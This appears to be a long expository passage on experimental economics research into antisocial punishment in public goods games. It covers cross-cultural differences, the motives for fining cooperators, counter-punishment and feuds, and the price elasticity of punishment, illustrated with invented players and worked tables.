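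*Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) estimated the targeting slope in each of the sixteen pools and found none that was positive, so the results do not show that people preferred to punish the most generous. Generally, a person who contributed one more token received 0.05 to 0.10 points less punishment, though in Riyadh and Muscat contributions made no significant difference. The spite formula predicts a slope of zero, but careless punishment would also produce one.

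The pool averages may hide a minority who behave differently. In the 2019 analysis by Bruhin and colleagues, the two-way punishers spent more on punishing a target the further that person's contribution exceeded their own, while the other type spent less. If both types live in the same city, the two-way punishers can be singling out generous players even though the average slope there is negative.

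### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for the reasons in two features of the wider society, norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law. They measured the norms with the World Values Survey, in which residents of each country rate how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or dodge fares on public transport. Their measure of the rule of law combines indicators of how much people trust contracts, the police and the courts, and of how likely crime is.

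Where most people disapprove of free riding, cooperators are doing what others expect, so nobody should want to fine them. People are also less likely to accept private revenge where they trust the courts and the police.

The results were consistent with both ideas. Students punished cooperators more harshly in countries where civic norms were weaker and where the rule of law was weaker, and both relationships remained significant at the 5 percent level when the two measures were in the same regression. Students from countries with stronger civic norms also punished free riders more, but the rule of law made no clear difference to how much students punished free riders.

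The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The regression uses nearly 20,000 decisions about whether to punish someone who had contributed as much or more, but the sixteen pools come from only fifteen countries, because Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland. The uncertainty estimates account for similarities within each group of four, but not between groups in the same country. Students in Samara may resemble one another in many ways unrelated to courts or tax evasion, so treating each Samara group as independent evidence about Russian law overstates the certainty of the relationship.

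The effects of the country scores are also hard to separate. Adding the rule of law to the regression reduces the estimated effect of civic norms by about a third. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was also related to how collectivist a society is, and Bryson and colleagues point out a strong negative relationship with national income. Fifteen countries are too few to establish which of these matters. Bryson and colleagues add that a readiness to punish cooperators might weaken the rule of law, rather than the reverse, or that a third factor might produce both.

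The simpler explanation that democracy reduces antisocial punishment does not fit the results very well. Yong (2008), in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, cites a commentary by the economist Herbert Gintis, who observed that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. But China scores poorly on all of these, and students in Chengdu punished cooperators less than students in Zurich did. Greece was a democracy, yet only Muscat had more antisocial punishment than Athens.

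Another problem is that the scores describe whole countries, while the participants were students. Undergraduates in one city may not share the average citizen's attitudes, and it is even less certain that they respond to strangers in a laboratory as older or poorer people would.

### Russia beyond the university

Gächter and Herrmann (2006), in *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite*, tested a much broader population of 566 people in Russia. The sample was divided by residence, urban or rural, and by age, with one group averaging about 20 and the other aged 30 or over. The older participants included factory workers and office staff, some nearly 70. Participants played in groups of three, and each member received half a token for every token in the pot. Everyone played one round with punishment and one without, in varying order.

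Participants in this design could punish only once, which largely removes revenge for earlier fines as a motive. Antisocial punishment still occurred in all four groups. Older city dwellers spent 78 percent as much per target on antisocial punishment as on punishing free riders. The figure was 70 percent among young rural participants, 39 percent among young urban ones and 35 percent among older villagers. It was 23 percent among students in Zurich who had played with changing groups.

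Punishment did not raise contributions in any of the four groups. When people played a round without punishment and then one with it, average contributions fell in every group, although the fall was not significant among older villagers. Those who gave less were mostly high contributors. Earnings were 29 to 45 percent lower with punishment than without, compared with about 14 percent lower in the Zurich experiment. A single round exaggerates the damage, because free riders who would contribute more after being punished have no later rounds in which to do so.

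National scores don't easily explain the differences within Russia. The older city dwellers and older villagers came from the same region and lived under the same courts, yet the city dwellers' ratio was more than twice the villagers'. Local conditions must matter, or perhaps familiarity, since the average older villager knew 43 percent of the other participants and the average older city dweller about 3 percent. Gächter and Herrmann also found that highly educated people and members of voluntary civic organisations were more likely to punish contributors. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that civic spirit discourages such punishment, at least at the level of individuals.

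The 2006 working paper calls all this punishment "spiteful", but the coding does not establish the motive. The published version, *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2011), describes it in its title and abstract as punishment of cooperators, which is safer.

### How well the pattern holds elsewhere

A larger set of experiments agrees with part of the original finding. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange, tested two plausible predictions about trust. Punishment might matter most in low-trust societies, where people expect others to contribute only under threat, or it might work best in high-trust societies, where people can rely on one another to contribute and to enforce the norm. According to the review article *Punishment*, the meta-analysis found that the threat of punishment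 raised cooperation more in wealthier and more trusting societies. The review also reports that the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias towards studies in which punishment worked, so the average benefit is probably smaller than the published results suggest.

Some comparisons between countries find no large differences in punishment. In one-round public goods games, people in the United States and Britain cooperated more than people in Morocco and Turkey, but peer punishment was similar in all four countries. The difference in cooperation came mostly from what people expected others to contribute. In a single round, fines come too late to change anyone's behaviour, so these results do not directly contradict the ten-round experiments. They suggest that differences between pools may depend on how a group's interaction develops as well as on habits people bring with them.

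The effect of punishment also depends on the rules of the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment again harmed cooperation. In a second game, the group's return depended on its smallest contribution instead of the total, so one free rider could spoil the result for everyone, and a generous contribution was of little use unless the others matched it. Under this rule, people punished significantly less, contributed substantially more than they did without punishment, and ended up better off.

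## Experiments that separate revenge from other motives

In the sixteen-city games, players spent ten rounds with the same three people and received many fines they could avenge, so the results could not show why someone like Dan pays to harm someone like Ann. If he is retaliating for an earlier fine, he may spare people who have never fined him, but if he just likes to see others lose, nothing Ann does will protect her. Experimenters have tried to separate these motives by designing games in which nobody has yet harmed anybody, or by changing a feature of the game that matters to only one motive.

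### Eight reasons to fine a cooperator

Researchers have suggested revenge and at least seven other reasons why Dan might fine Ann.

| Motive | Whom Dan should fine | When he should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Whoever he thinks has fined him | When nobody has fined him yet |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | Whoever he expects to fine him now, usually a high contributor | When that person cannot punish |
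| Spite | Everyone | When fines cost more than the other's loss is worth to him |
| Competition for rank | People level with him or slightly ahead | When a fine costs him as much as it costs the target |
| Do-gooder derogation | The most generous member | When nobody gains by looking generous |
| Conformity | Anyone far from the usual contribution, above or below | When everyone contributes alike |
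| Pressure to give more | Anyone who could give more, so never a full contributor | When there are no later rounds |
| Error | Anybody | When players understand the game and take care |

Pre-emptive retaliation, which Fehr and Gächter called spiteful revenge, is the motive easiest to confuse with ordinary revenge. It doesn't protect Dan, because neither he nor Ann sees the other's choice in time to change their own. Since Ann has not harmed him yet, and may never do so, the fine he imposes on her doesn't quite count as negative reciprocity.

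A competitive person may want to rank higher or to win by as much as possible. Dan is already ahead of Ann, so only the second motive gives him a reason to fine her.

### What each design removes

Players can still take blind revenge when an experiment conceals who fined whom and shuffles the order of contributions. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus*, a review of explanations for antisocial punishment, that anyone except the top contributor may suppose that a fine came from a more cooperative person.

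Giving players new partners every round removes most of the incentive to punish people to make them give more, because their later partners collect the benefit. It doesn't prevent blind revenge or affect the other motives.

Fines in the first round of a longer game can't be revenge for earlier fines, but players know that more rounds are coming, so Dan might fine Ann to make her contribute more or to show that he is dangerous. Sylwester and colleagues report that first-round punishment of cooperators was rare in the sixteen cities.

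A game with a single round rules out revenge for earlier fines, and nobody can profit later from fining others into giving more. But Dan may still fine Ann because he expects her to fine him. This can also happen when everyone must choose their fines before receiving any. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to take away Ann's power to punish. None of these designs rules out spite, rivalry, resentment of generosity, conformity or error.

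Single-round games still produce a lot of antisocial punishment in some places, as Gächter and Herrmann's Russian experiment showed. But punishers in these games may be reacting to punishment they anticipate. Sylwester and colleagues report that in Gächter and Herrmann's 2009 comparison of Russia and Switzerland, participants in both countries accurately predicted the level of antisocial punishment. People who can foresee fines against cooperators can presumably foresee fines against free riders too.

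### One round at two prices

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, used a single-round game and varied what punishment could achieve. In their main experiment, 213 students in Zurich played a three-person prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. A lone defector earned 44 while the two cooperators earned 24 each. In any group with both cooperators and defectors, a defector finished 20 tokens ahead of a cooperator before any fines.

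Players chose their fines before they knew what the others had done. Each player filled in four screens, one for each combination of choices the other two could have made, and stated whom to fine in that case and by how much. This meant that nobody was responding to a fine or to a choice they had seen.

In one version of the game, each token spent on punishment took 3⅓ tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector. In the other, it took 1 token from either, so punishing someone did not change the gap in tokens between punisher and target. The table shows the share of players who punished each kind of target.

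| Punisher and target | Fines that cost the target more | Fines that cost both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators fining defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators fining cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors fining defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors fining cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

When fines were cheap, 16 of the 47 defectors punished people who had cooperated. None of the 46 defectors did so when a fine could not widen the gap between their own payoff and the cooperator's. Falk and colleagues conclude that the defectors punished to increase their lead.

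By contrast, cooperators who punished took an average of 8.0 tokens from defectors at the high price and 8.3 at the low one, so at the high price they spent about 2.5 times as much to do nearly the same damage. They could not have been trying to reduce inequality, because at the high price no fine would do so. Falk and colleagues infer that cooperators mainly wanted to harm people who had acted unfairly, which is negative reciprocity in a fairly pure form. Daniel Houser and Erte Xiao found something similar in 2010, in a game in which one player divides a sum and the other can pay a dollar to take back any amount. Sylwester and colleagues report that two thirds of the punishers in that game took more than they needed to make earnings equal. Bone and Raihani, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, attribute more of the punishment of defectors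 to a desire for equality.

The Zurich results also bear on pre-emptive retaliation, although Falk and colleagues do not discuss it. Most cooperators punished, and those who did caused about as much damage at either price, so defectors had nearly as much to fear in both versions. If defectors had been getting even in advance, at least a few would probably have paid the higher price, as the cooperators did. They also punished fellow defectors about as often as they punished cooperators, who were more likely to fine them. This isn't conclusive, since defectors may have expected fewer fines when fines were expensive, or may care less about getting even than cooperators do.

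Do-gooder derogation also explains these results poorly. It predicts that defectors will single out cooperators, especially when cooperators are cheaper to hurt, but defectors did not do this. Wanting to finish first doesn't explain much either, because a cooperator was already 20 tokens behind a defector.

The remaining possible motives are a wish for a bigger lead and plain spite, and comparing the two prices cannot separate them. By the spite formula, a player whose weight on others' losses lies between 0.4 and 1 would fine everybody in the cheap version and nobody in the other. The results therefore rule out spite strong enough to make a player spend one token to destroy one of someone else's, but a milder spite unrelated to who is ahead remains possible.

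Answering hypothetical questions may also encourage people to be nastier than they would be to a real person. Falk and colleagues therefore had another 102 students play the cheap version by responding to what the others had actually done. Of the 23 defectors, 4 (17.4 percent) fined a cooperator, compared with 34.0 percent when the questions were hypothetical. With so few defectors, the difference could easily be chance. However, cooperators' fines against defectors almost doubled in size, as one might expect if anger at an actual free rider drives them.

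The defectors apparently did not care much whom they punished. Similarly, a 2008 experiment by Page, Putterman and Garcia, cited by Sylwester and colleagues, found that free riders, the most likely antisocial punishers, are less willing than cooperators to pay for information about what others contributed. *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same* (Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) treats the two kinds of punisher as a single group. That is too strong a claim for the Zurich experiment, where 45 of the 73 cooperators in the cheap version fined only defectors.

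### Burning a stranger's money

Some games remove contributions. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) describes a joy-of-destruction game in which two players each receive some money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying money brings no material gain, and since neither player has been generous or stingy, there is no norm to enforce and no do-gooder to resent.

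The players repeated the game under one of two conditions. In the open version, both could see what the other had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random process also destroyed money, so a player who lost some could not tell how much of the loss was deliberate. Players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions when they could hide it and only rarely when they could not. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes Abbink and Sadrieh's explanation that players in the open version stopped because they feared retaliation.

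The 40 percent probably overstates pure nastiness. Because the game repeats, a player who loses money may blame the other player, even when chance was responsible, and destroy something in return. *The moral costs of nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) avoided this with a one-round version. Both players start with the same amount and can pay to reduce what the other has. In one condition, the other player's money might also disappear by chance. Sylwester and colleagues report that about 11 percent of the experiment's Ukrainian participants destroyed money in the plain condition and 25 percent did when they could blame chance.

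Roughly one person in nine harmed a stranger who had done nothing, and more did so when they could feel less responsible. A few may have done it because they expected the other player to harm them. Such pre-emptive retaliation is hard to rule out in any game in which both players can harm each other. It could also explain part of the increase, if players thought the other would be tempted by the same excuse.

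People may also destroy money because the experiment gives them nothing else to do. Sylwester and colleagues call this an action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. They point to a 2009 experiment by Rand and others in which players could pay to reward one another as well as to punish. Punishment almost disappeared, while rewards stayed common. The rates of destruction in joy-of-destruction games are therefore poor estimates of how often people would harm strangers if they had other options.

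But people also give up money to keep others from gaining, even when a kinder option is available. In 1995 Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Nakamura changed the public goods game so that every contributed token returned 1.43 tokens to its owner and to everyone else. A player therefore earned the most by contributing everything, but Sylwester and colleagues report that many held some back. Withholding a token cost its owner 0.43 and each of the others 1.43, so it improved the owner's relative position by a full token. Saijo and Nakamura concluded that some people value their ranking above their earnings. Some players might instead have carried over a habit from the ordinary game, in which holding back is more profitable.

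### Resentment of generous people

Joy-of-destruction games show that some people will harm a stranger who has not been generous, but they don't test whether generosity itself provokes people. Parks and Stone (2010) came across this question by accident while studying how groups tolerate members who abuse a shared resource. In *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, they report that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot towards the resource and then used little of it, even though losing such a member makes everyone else poorer.

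Two follow-up studies produced the same result and ruled out the possibility that participants thought the generous member was confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some participants thought the generous person set an undesirable standard, which is do-gooder derogation. Others saw a rule breaker, which is closer to conformity. Washington State University reports that participants often said the person was making them look bad, and occasionally suspected ulterior motives. The generous member had fined nobody, so revenge is not a plausible explanation. However, wanting someone out of the group differs from paying to harm them, and these studies do not show how many participants would have paid.

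Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy*, used a public goods game with real fines. In the control condition, members of four-person groups contributed and could then punish one another. The other condition added an observer, who saw each member's contribution and chose one member as a partner for a trust game. In that game, the observer entrusts money to the partner and hopes to get some back. This gave members a reason to look more generous than the rest, either by giving more or by making the most generous member give less.

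The best cooperators received five times as much punishment when members were competing to be chosen, according to the researchers' account in Social Science Space's *Why We Sometimes Hate the Good Guy* (2018). The fines held down the best cooperators' contributions. University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018) adds that members punished this way even though it reduced the whole group's benefits.

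Pleasant and Barclay found that changes in contributions, more punishment of free riders, and confusion did not explain the difference. Revenge was possible in both conditions, so it can hardly explain a fivefold difference unless competition also made people more vengeful. The experiment is the best evidence that do-gooder derogation can motivate costly punishment. It is weaker evidence about Muscat or Athens, where players were anonymous and nobody was choosing partners. Players there might have punished generosity out of habits that make sense where reputations matter, but the experiment did not test that.

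Competition between groups can have a similar effect. Sylwester and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment with Swiss army platoons, in which soldiers did not direct antisocial punishment at others just for belonging to a different platoon. When the platoons competed, soldiers mostly punished members of the other platoon, both cooperators and free riders.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, which leaves both with nothing. In a few societies, a small fraction of people rejected offers of more than half. Neither rivalry nor mild spite can explain this, because someone who turns down 70 out of 100 gives up 70 to take 30 from the proposer. Sylwester and colleagues report that these rejections happened mostly in cultures with strong gift-giving customs, and that researchers attributed them to a reluctance to be indebted to the giver.

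### Whether the rest could be mistakes

Some antisocial punishment may be an attempt to raise the group's contributions. Someone who contributed 4 tokens might fine someone who contributed 6, hoping that person will contribute 10 next time. If that were the usual motive, antisocial punishment should come mainly from people who care about later rounds. Sylwester and colleagues cite a Spanish study by Espín and others (2012) that found the opposite: people who discounted the future heavily did more of it. They also cite Umut Ones and Louis Putterman (2007), who grouped habitual antisocial punishers together and found that they continued to punish even in the last rounds, when no improvement could follow.

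In 2003, David Masclet and three colleagues compared ordinary fines with reprimands that cost nobody anything. People punished low contributors in both versions, but punished high contributors only with fines. Someone who wanted a high contributor to give more or conform to the group could have used a reprimand. Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce the target's earnings rather than change the target's behaviour.

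The same result counts against confusion, because careless players should misdirect reprimands about as often as fines. The Zurich results also count against it. Falk and colleagues let nobody start until everyone had answered the practice questions correctly, and none of the 93 students in the equal-cost version fined a cooperator. In the cheap version, 6.8 percent of cooperators fined another cooperator, compared with 34.0 percent of defectors. If all the cooperators who did this did it by mistake, and defectors made mistakes at the same rate, error would explain about a fifth of the defectors' figure. Defectors may be more careless than cooperators, but then some should also have fined cooperators by mistake in the equal-cost version.

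People can pass a comprehension test and still press the wrong key or fine others half at random out of boredom. Bryson and colleagues are therefore too confident when they argue that players in such experiments know exactly what they are doing because those who fail the test cannot take part. Sylwester and colleagues calculated that players in Muscat fined both a higher and a lower contributor in the same round on 11 percent of the occasions when they could punish. Spite or carelessness would explain this better than blind revenge on a suspected cooperator.

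The amount of antisocial punishment that remains without revenge varies by place. In the low-price version of the Zurich game, 16 of 120 players, or 13 percent, fined cooperators when they had no earlier fine to avenge. Psychologists' usual test of social preferences classifies a similar share of people, about 12 percent, as competitive, though the match may be a coincidence. In some groups in Russia, antisocial punishment without revenge rivaled the punishment of free riders. Antisocial punishment therefore doesn't require revenge for past fines, although revenge may well add to it in longer games. Confusion probably explains only a small part of the remaining punishment in Zurich. It could explain more in Muscat or Riyadh, because the sixteen-city experiment used a single price and had no reprimands, so it lacks the comparisons that provide evidence against confusion elsewhere.

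## Experiments in which the punished can hit back

In most public goods experiments, free riders could only guess who had fined them, so cooperators could punish without much fear of reprisals. The high contributions in Zurich may have depended on this anonymity, which people who confront a colleague or a neighbour rarely have. Several economists therefore added a stage that allows counter-punishment, in which players learn who fined them and can punish them for it.

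### One exchange in three stages

Suppose again that Dan is the only free rider and that Ann assigns him five points. He then learns that the points came from her and assigns her five in return.

| Player | After contributions | After Ann fines Dan | After Dan replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24 | 19 | 4 |
| Ben | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Cleo | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Dan | 44 | 29 | 24 |
| Group | 116 | 96 | 76 |

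Fining Dan costs Ann 5 tokens if he doesn't retaliate and 20 if he does. If he retaliates a quarter of the time, her expected loss is 8.75 tokens. Ben and Cleo risk nothing, so the retaliation stage makes second-order free riding more tempting.

Dan's reply costs him 5 tokens and earns him nothing in this round. He is still worse off for free riding, since he ends with 24 tokens and would have had 32 by contributing. But if Ann stops fining him as a result, he saves 15 tokens in every later round. Counter-punishment can therefore be a way to deter future fines as well as to take revenge.

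### Fewer fines, and less effect

In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, Nikiforakis (2004) ran such a game with 60 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. The first two stages followed Fehr and Gächter's rules. In the third, players could punish only the people who had just punished them. The students played ten rounds with all three stages and ten without punishment, either in fixed groups or in groups that changed every round. Another 24 students served as a control, in which players could punish but not punish back.

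Players fined back after about a quarter of the 136 fines in the changing groups and 30 percent of the 91 fines in the fixed groups. These counter-fines were at least as large as the original fine in 68 percent of cases in the changing groups and 85 percent in the fixed groups.

In the fixed groups, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and counter-punishment, compared with 14.8 in the control groups. They fell during the game, and 54 percent of players contributed nothing in the last round. In the changing groups, the average without punishment was 3.6. The working paper reports an average of 3.8 with both kinds of punishment, although its three session averages imply about 5.0. Both figures are far below the control groups' 10.4.

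Players imposed significantly fewer fines than in Zurich, even though there was much more free riding to punish. Only about 30 percent of the people fined contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Zurich's fixed groups and 78 percent in its changing ones. Weak fines can't explain the difference in the fixed groups, where the average fine was larger than in Zurich. Even people who did not hit back seldom raised their contributions. Nikiforakis suggests that they saw how few cooperators were willing to punish and expected cooperation to collapse anyway.

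Groups earned less than they did without punishment in nine of the ten rounds when groups changed and in six of the ten when they were fixed. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports lower earnings and a reluctance to punish free riders, and attributes counter-punishment to a mixture of motives.

### What players know about the fines

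At Royal Holloway, nobody could defend a punisher, because players saw only the fines they had received themselves. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, varied what players could see about fines in a study of 120 students in Rennes. Each version of the game had six fixed groups of four, who played for 20 rounds. In every version with an extra stage, players could punish anyone in the group.

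| What players learned before they could punish again | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No second chance to punish | 15.5 |
| Who had fined them, but not who had fined others | 7.2 |
| Who had fined others, but not who had fined them | 16.2 |
| Who had fined whom | 10.6 |
| Who had fined whom, with five punishment stages in all | 9.9 |

Players contributed less than half the usual amount when they knew only who had fined them. They earned an average of 19.9 tokens a round in that version, about what they would have earned if nobody contributed and nobody could punish.

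In all three versions with one extra stage, players assigned less than half as many points in the first punishment stage as they did when it was the only one. Fear of reprisals is only part of the reason, because this happened even when players could not see who had punished them. Players could also wait until the later stage to punish, and in the version that hid punishers' identities there was little free riding to punish. The behaviour of heavy punishers is better evidence of deterrence. When players could see who had punished them but not who had punished others, those who had punished more than average assigned about half a point less in the next round for each point they received in reply.

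Results were even worse with five stages of punishment. The average player received 4.1 punishment points a round, which destroyed about 41 percent of first-stage earnings, not counting what the punishers paid. Average earnings stayed below 20 tokens throughout the session. Denant-Boemont and colleagues report that punishment surged in the last stage, when nobody could retaliate, and think that some players had waited until it was safe to punish.

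### Retaliation and its lookalikes

A fine imposed after other fines may be retaliation, but it may also be an attempt to make people punish properly. *In Broad Daylight*, by Kamei and Putterman, distinguishes three cases. If Ann fines Dan for free riding and he fines her back, he is retaliating against a justified fine. If Dan fines Ann although she contributed, and Cleo fines him for it, Cleo is punishing an attack on a cooperator. If Ben leaves Ann to fine Dan alone and she fines Ben for it, she is punishing a failure to punish.

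Only retaliation directly undermines enforcement, because it makes fining free riders more expensive. Cleo's fine protects people who contribute, and Ann's gives Ben a reason to do his share. Both fines still destroy tokens and may provoke retaliation.

The three are easy to confuse in the data. Ann's fine against Ben counts as antisocial punishment by Herrmann and colleagues' definition, because Ben contributed as much as she did. If Ann hits back at Dan after he fines her without justification, she is both taking revenge and defending cooperation.

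The Rennes experiment allows a rough comparison of the effects of retaliation and of punishing people who punish too little. Letting players see who had fined them lowered average contributions by 8.3 tokens when they could not see other people's fines and by 5.6 when they could. Letting them see other people's fines raised contributions by only 0.7 tokens when they could not see who had fined them and by 3.4 when they could, and neither increase was significant. Players who saw other people's fines did punish those who had punished less than average, who then punished more in the next round, but this did not make up for the retaliation. The experiment does not fully separate the two effects, because players who could see other people's fines but not who had fined them apparently took revenge on whoever had fined others most.

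In 2006 the economists Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman published an experiment that made retaliation almost impossible. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe an earlier version. Players saw a record of how much each person had punished above-average, average and below-average contributors over the past three rounds, but it did not show who had fined whom. Every third round, they could punish one another based on this record. People who had punished high contributors received the most punishment, and both contributions and earnings were higher than without this extra punishment stage.

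However, players who had punished low contributors also received more punishment than players who had not. The reverse would be needed to make reluctant people punish free riders. The extra stage apparently worked instead by discouraging the punishment of cooperators.

Kamei and Putterman are more optimistic about counter-punishment in general. Their groups of four stayed together for fifteen rounds, with the same price of punishment as in Ann's game. They tested six versions in which players could respond to earlier fines, and only one harmed cooperation and earnings. In that version, players learned only who had fined them, had a separate stage for hitting back, and could not recognise one another in the next round. In the most successful version, everyone could see all the fines and punish anybody, and players kept the same identification numbers and saw on-screen reminders of past behaviour.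 Contributions and earnings were significantly higher than in a comparable game without these features.

This seems to conflict with the Rennes results, where contributions were lower even when players could see every fine, although that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Reputation may explain the discrepancy. Players in Rennes received new labels each round, so others couldn't tell who had punished cooperators in earlier rounds, whereas the successful groups in Kamei and Putterman's experiment could.

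Revealing who punished whom may also matter less than other features of a game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied this feature and 13 others in online games with 7,100 participants. Revealing who punished whom was not among the six features the paper lists as best predicting whether punishment helped. But the games had no separate stage for retaliation, so a player who wanted to hit back had to wait until the next round.

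### Feuds with no fixed end

A fixed number of punishment stages limits how far retaliation can go, and no one can retaliate against punishment in the last stage. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) instead had no fixed number. Whenever someone punished, another stage followed in which anyone could respond.

Players saw the danger of feuds and mostly avoided starting them. When a feud could carry over into later rounds, they punished free riders much less, and contributions and earnings fell increasingly behind those in a game where nobody could take revenge. The working paper, Nikiforakis and Engelmann's *Feuds in the Laboratory* (2008), found no significant difference in total earnings between the two games. Both results can hold if the gap started small and widened gradually.

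That experiment lasted ten rounds, which might be too short for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. Engelmann and Nikiforakis therefore ran a similar game for 30 rounds with 120 students in Melbourne (*In the long-run we are all dead*, 2012). Ten groups could not punish, ten had a single punishment stage with anonymous punishers, and ten could keep punishing until everybody stopped or ran out of money.

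Average contributions were similar under the two kinds of punishment, at 13.5 tokens with a single stage and 12.6 with open-ended punishment, compared with 5.2 without any. Over the last 15 rounds, players earned an average of 22.7 tokens without punishment, 27.7 with a single stage and 24.3 with open-ended punishment. The single stage raised earnings significantly, but open-ended punishment did not, because some players kept feuding and the amount spent on punishment never declined. The difference between 27.7 and 24.3 is not significant (p = 0.33), so the experiment gives good reason to doubt that open-ended punishment raises earnings, but weaker evidence that it does worse than a single stage.

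Feuds are more likely when people disagree about what is fair. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, created this disagreement by making the public good worth more to some players than to others. Suppose each token in the pot pays 0.5 tokens to Ann and Ben but only 0.3 to Cleo and Dan. If Ann and Ben contribute 20 tokens each and Cleo and Dan contribute 10 each, Ann earns 30 and Dan earns 28. Ann may think Dan should be fined for giving half as much as she did, while Dan may think he has done more than enough because he still earned less than she did.

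Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud in groups with this kind of conflict. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the gains. Feuds can start without spite, because both sides can believe they are enforcing a fair rule.

Groups seem to do better when they punish with restraint at the beginning. In a game where earlier play affects later rounds, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that successful groups punished cautiously and that people who were punished did not hit back. Heavy early punishment often provoked retaliation. They think successful groups shared an understanding from the start of when punishment was appropriate.

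### When a feud dies out and when it grows

An experimenter can describe a feud by the probability that a person replies to a punishment, the size of the reply relative to the punishment, and the number of punishments in the chain. The reply ratio, *r*, is the probability of a reply multiplied by its average relative size. If Dan replies to half the fines he receives with fines of the same size, *r* is 0.5.

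If both sides have the same ratio and it stays constant, the expected size of the *n*th blow is

first blow × *r*ⁿ⁻¹.

Ann's five points take 15 tokens from Dan. The table shows the expected damage from each later blow.

| Reply ratio | First blow | Second | Third | Fourth | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 | No limit |

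If each punishment is expected to be *r* times as large as the last, punishments shrink towards zero when *r* is below 1, and their expected total is the first punishment divided by (1 − *r*). When *r* is above 1, punishments are expected to grow until the players run out of money or stages.

In the fixed groups at Royal Holloway, players answered 30 percent of fines. If their replies were about as large as the fines on average, each round of retaliation would do about 0.3 times as much damage as the one before, and a fine of 15 tokens would lead to only about 21 tokens of damage in all. For the damage to grow from round to round, replies would have to average more than 3.3 times the size of the fines they answered. Escalation was therefore probably not the main problem in that experiment. The possibility of a reply did more harm by discouraging cooperators from punishing at all. But these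 players could reply only once, so nobody could answer a reply, and people may be readier to do that once a quarrel has begun.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe two longer exchanges from Rennes. In one, a player who had contributed 12 tokens assigned five punishment points to a player who had contributed nothing, and that player assigned one back. They then exchanged three, two and two points. In the other, the sequence was one, one, two, one and two. Both feuds lasted until the final stage, and neither had a steady ratio between one punishment and the next. These illustrations don't show how common such feuds were.

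The reply ratio also depends on whether punishment is measured in points or tokens. A point in Rennes removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, as in Zurich, so it took more from a rich free rider than from a cooperator. The five-point fine in the first exchange destroyed 16.4 tokens and the one-point reply destroyed 2.1, so the ratio was 0.20 in points but 0.13 in tokens.

The length of a chain alone can be misleading. If players reply only half the time, but with three times the force, the average chain has two blows, yet *r* is 1.5 and a few long feuds cause most of the damage. If players always reply, but with half the force, the chains are longer but soon become harmless.

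The observed ratio also leaves out fines that players were too afraid to impose. If everyone expects Dan to retaliate harshly, nobody will fine him, and his group will seem peaceful. An experimenter can detect this by counting how often free riders go unpunished, or by asking players in advance how they would respond to each possible fine, much as Falk and colleagues did for contributions.

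## How punishment responds to its price

The threat of retaliation discourages punishment partly by making it more expensive. Economists have also changed the price directly, by setting what a player pays to take each token from someone else. If people punish less when the price rises, they are weighing punishment against money. If they punish just as much, they may be too angry to calculate, or may be following a rule they think is worth following at any price.

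### Demand curves and elasticity

A demand curve for punishment shows how much punishment people buy at each price. To draw one, an experimenter holds the offence fixed, varies what the punisher pays to remove each token from the offender, and records how many tokens the punisher removes. The offence has to stay fixed because people punish serious free riding more heavily. If contributions fell while the price rose, the extra free riding could hide the effect of the price.

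Price elasticity measures how strongly demand responds:

elasticity = percentage change in tokens removed ÷ percentage change in price.

In a hypothetical example, the price of removing one token rises from 0.20 to 0.30 tokens, a 40 percent increase relative to the midpoint of 0.25.

| Invented example | Removed at 0.20 | Removed at 0.30 | Spent at 0.20 | Spent at 0.30 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
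| Ann punishing Dan | 15 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.56 |
| Dan punishing Ann | 15 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

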